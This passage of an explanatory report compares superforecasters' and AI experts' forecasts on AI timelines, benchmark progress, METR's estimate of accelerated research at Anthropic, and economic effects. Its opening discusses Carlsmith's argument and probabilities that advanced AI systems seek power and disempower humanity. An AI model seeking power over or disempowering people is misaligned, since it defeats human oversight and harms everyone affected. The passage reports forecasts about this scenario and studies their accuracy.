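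Carlsmith's first step is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, can make and carry out plans, and understands what it would gain from having power. The median AI expert among the superforecasters gave this a 75% chance, and the median non-expert gave it 60%. This difference is consistent with technical knowledge raising forecasts, but the groups overlapped almost completely, with answers ranging from 9% to 91.5% among experts and from 5% to 90% among non-experts. Cliff's delta between them is about 0.15, and with so few people, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

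Knowledge of AI made no clear difference to estimates of the overall risk either. Three of the ten experts and two of the eleven non-experts gave existential catastrophe a chance of 5% or more. Another non-expert answered "20% or around 0%".

The reviewers then discussed their forecasts, other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update in May 2023. By then the median for the first step was 80%, compared with 67.5% in the original reviews and 65% in Carlsmith's own report. New members and the release of GPT-4 may have caused some of the rise, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much people learned from the discussion. But the final group was more confident than Carlsmith that such AI would be feasible, and it still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%. The group disagreed with Carlsmith mainly on the later steps. For instance, if AI systems had already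 sought power in ways that did enormous damage, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that they would go on to disempower humanity, and the superforecasters gave 5%.

### Forecasters who specialise in AI

A few people with strong forecasting records focus mainly on AI, and most of them expect very fast change. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project topped the all-time rankings on a forecasting platform run by RAND and has done machine learning research. Lifland is not a superforecaster in LEAP's sense, but has both the forecasting record and the technical background relevant to this explanation.

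The group's forecast dates moved much earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in spring its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland moved his date from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

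The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They all now expect a company to have AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

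Technical knowledge allowed the group to turn METR's estimate into a forecast within days. They extrapolated several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out, and most of the resulting dates fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also filtered their own model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers was February 2027.

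It had not let them foresee the acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Their new dates also depend heavily on a single estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe, also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). But the two groups are not fully independent, because Lifland and Sentinel's leader, Nuño Sempere, both belonged to the forecasting team Samotsvety.

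These dates are about two decades earlier than the LEAP panel's median dates for AGI in spring 2026. METR's report had not appeared by then, and the definitions differ, but these two factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Technical knowledge in general can't explain it either, since LEAP's experts had plenty of it and gave a median of 2050, three years later than the superforecasters. Todd also judged that AI experts' recent forecasts had been too slow, though less so than those of superforecasters.

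Peter McCluskey is a superforecaster by FRI's definition and took part in both the XPT and the economic survey. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), McCluskey reports giving rapid AI progress by 2030 a 49% chance in LEAP's version of the survey, whereas superforecasters as a group gave it about 13% in the original survey. McCluskey's probability was the highest of any superforecaster in the economic survey. McCluskey also expected the US economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make it about 260 times as large. The superforecasters' median forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5% a year, which would make the economy 1.6 times as large over 20 years.

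McCluskey's reasons for disagreeing are mostly economic. If AI can do the work of people, adding more AI affects output in the same way as rapid population growth, and the main limit on growth becomes how fast factories can build robots. Companies staffed mostly by AI could also replace existing firms, so growth would not have to wait for those firms to reorganise. McCluskey thought other participants had stayed too close to historical growth rates, or had imagined that AI would advance rapidly until 2030 and then stop. These arguments don't require knowing more about chips or algorithms than other superforecasters do, and many of them could accept all of McCluskey's technical claims and still expect growth of 3%.

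These forecasters can't be taken to show what superforecasters in general would believe if they learned more about AI. Skilled forecasters who study AI and conclude that it will change everything have strong reasons to join a group devoted to AI timelines and to write about their surprise at a survey's cautious results, while those who conclude that it will change little have no reason to join and are less likely to write. Good Judgment's AI experts came from a pool of people known for accurate forecasts about world events, and they disagreed about AI almost as widely as possible.

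## Which group has been closer to the truth

Some of the forecasts made since 2022 can now be checked. Both groups underestimated progress in AI capabilities, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters were further off than experts. The groups still disagree on the economic questions, most of which won't have answers until 2030 or later.

### The tournament's resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first accuracy scores from the XPT in September 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all with known outcomes by mid-2025. The scored questions concern AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

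Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between a forecaster at the 50th percentile and one at the 57th. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

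Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

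The two groups differed more in their AI forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The Brier scores (lower is better) treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event that happened, and are not FRI's own scores.

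| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.64 | 1.17 |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on each of these four outcomes, but both groups did worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

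A single event like the Olympiad result does little to separate the groups. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, but their Brier score was only 0.24 better on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, because both groups had put more than 90% on the wrong outcome. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored 0.001 and the experts 0.015. With that advantage of 0.014 per question, superforecasters could make up the 0.24 on about 17 similar questions in which the unlikely event didn't happen, and the tournament had many questions about unlikely events. Averaged over 38 questions, all four AI surprises together would put the experts ahead by just 0.05, which helps explain how the groups could tie overall.

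Comparing the probabilities directly favours the experts more. A reader who started with no idea which group understands AI progress better should be about 79% confident that it is the experts after the Olympiad result alone (3.7 ÷ 4.7). All four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 and the reader's confidence would pass 98%.

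Both groups were too optimistic on some of the climate questions, but superforecasters were closer because they expected slower progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These technologies depend on people building expensive plants, as many of AI's economic effects may, but two questions are too few to show that superforecasters are generally better at forecasting this kind of progress.

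### Benchmarks since 2025

LEAP's early results suggest that the two groups shared an error, but one of those results rests on few problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) account of wave 4 pointed out that this meant five correct answers out of 15. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more problems than those models had between them, a smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

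The small sample also makes the score a noisy measure of ability. If the 15 problems were a random selection from a much larger set, five correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%. That uncertainty doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the question concerns the best score on record. FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or more, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Since experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions in that wave, the result is better evidence that the panel was too cautious than that either group was closer to the truth.

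The forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In wave 8, superforecasters expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and experts expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

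The superforecasters' median will be right only if the record rises by no more than another 13% in that time. At the earlier pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the record would pass six hours. Both groups' medians were therefore probably far too low, and the six-minute difference between them hardly matters. Superforecasters were also slightly more optimistic than experts on this question, so the tournament's pattern did not hold.

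Some specialists also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made on 14 January that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, a model released two and a half months after it reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. This shortage will also make later forecasts of the time horizon harder to score.

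In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, AI Digest asked 421 people who follow AI closely to forecast AI progress in 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than most superforecasters did.

| Test | Skill | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
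| RE-Bench | AI research, where 1 is a human expert's standard | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than the XPT's, and their errors went in both directions. But the participants were forecasting only one year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. Some participants in the newer survey may also have seen much of the progress before they answered. OpenAI's o3 model alone raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers later updated the figures they showed participants.

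People who expected advanced AI soon did not forecast more accurately. Those who thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores, but those who expected this later were slightly more accurate overall, by a margin that chance could explain. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was likewise almost unrelated to their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The capability results give little help in choosing between economic forecasts, because someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still doubt that high scores will let AI replace many workers.

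### A doubling of speed at one company

Scores could have exceeded forecasts because progress accelerated or because forecasters underestimated steady progress. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far of acceleration. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company studying internal data and interviewing about 15 staff.

The public estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as between March 2024 and October 2025.

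Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Models are also close to the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Models could improve twice as fast on such tasks without their usefulness to a real organisation also growing twice as fast.

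The result is not the threefold acceleration that METR (2025) asked about in its pilot with FRI. The table sets out the differences.

| | Pilot question | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Effective compute | Index of benchmark scores |
| Models | Those of any developer | Anthropic's |
| Earlier period | Start of 2018 to start of 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Faster period | Two years, ending before 2029 | About one year, from October 2025 |
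| Increase in speed | Three times or more | About two times |

The pilot question requires six years of progress, measured at the earlier rate, to happen in two years. If progress stayed at twice that rate, two years would produce only four years' worth. Progress at twice the earlier rate in the first year and four times in the second would be enough.

The difference in earlier periods further complicates the comparison and could bring the new estimate closer to the pilot's threshold. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first reasoning models came out in autumn 2024, within the earlier period that METR used. If progress in that period was already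 1.5 times as fast as from 2018 to 2024, doubling it would mean three times the 2018–2024 rate. This is only suggestive, because neither Epoch's measures nor Anthropic's index measures effective compute.

The pilot question stays open until the end of 2028. The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, so a "yes" would favour the experts' median by 2.5 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.15 to 1 (92% against 80%). METR's estimate makes a "yes" more likely than it seemed in 2025, but it doesn't yet show which group gave the better probability.

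Some specialists outside the survey also did not expect the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models' scores made that interpretation hard to defend, but few forecasters of any kind had access to them.

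### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The superforecasters' doubts in the pilot were partly about whether good AI researchers would speed up progress much, so the cause of Anthropic's acceleration matters as well as its size. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

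If that is right, AI must have sped up the research itself by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. If software used to contribute half of the total, it would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If it used to contribute two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

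Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates today's figure at ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

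Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but if AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). Tadepalli calculates that increases in research compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

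The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since a company might buy the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster. But it also matters for future progress, because a speed-up that depends on more research compute can continue only as fast as the company can get chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR could test for a shortage of research compute.

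METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so the acceleration so far comes mostly from people working with AI. This fits the experts' expectation that AI would speed up research, but it does not answer the pilot's harder question of what would happen if AI could replace the researchers.

### Why the economic forecasts remain untested

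Growth figures so far are consistent with the slow forecasts. World output grew by about 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, far below the 15% that the XPT asked about, and US output grew by a little over 2% in 2025. Superforecasters and AI experts both gave a median forecast of 2.5% a year for US growth in 2025–2029, so these figures don't favour one group over the other. They count only against people who expected AI to have raised growth sharply by now, and few survey participants did.

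Even around 2050, a single five-year average of US growth may not show which group's median forecast was closer. Without assuming any particular speed of AI progress, superforecasters' median forecast was 2.5% growth and AI experts' was 3.0%. US growth commonly varies by about two percentage points from year to year, so chance alone can move a five-year average nearly a point away from the underlying rate.

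AI companies' revenue is an earlier indicator of economic demand, and even enthusiasts underestimated it. The median participant in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it had been about $6.4 billion a year earlier, so revenue grew almost fivefold, while many participants had assumed it would grow two- to threefold.

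In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Todd points out that much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased, even without either company speeding up.

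These revenues were also still tiny compared with the economy. The $24 billion increase in 2025 equals about 0.08% of US output, which is around $30 trillion a year. If revenue grew fivefold again, the next increase would equal about 0.4% of output, and the one after that about 2%. A strong exponential trend can therefore barely show up in national statistics until shortly before it becomes important. The calculation overstates the likely effect on growth, since some of the revenue comes from abroad and some replaces spending on other things. It also assumes that revenue can keep growing this fast, which forecasters who expect slow diffusion would doubt.

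The employment data are just as inconclusive. US unemployment was still below 5% at the end of 2025, far from the 10–20% that Amodei warned of, but his five-year window runs until 2030. Hiring of beginners has fallen much more than other hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies when LEAP asked in late 2025, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The fall came after ChatGPT's release, but technology companies can also cut junior hiring because money is tight or because they hired too many people earlier.

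Several of the XPT's economic questions will resolve in 2030, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. A LEAP question about self-driving taxis' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 should give a clearer result sooner. Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly on it, and the median expert expected 7.3%. A result well below that would support the superforecasters' doubts about how fast a working technology spreads, which is where their forecasts still differ most from the experts'.
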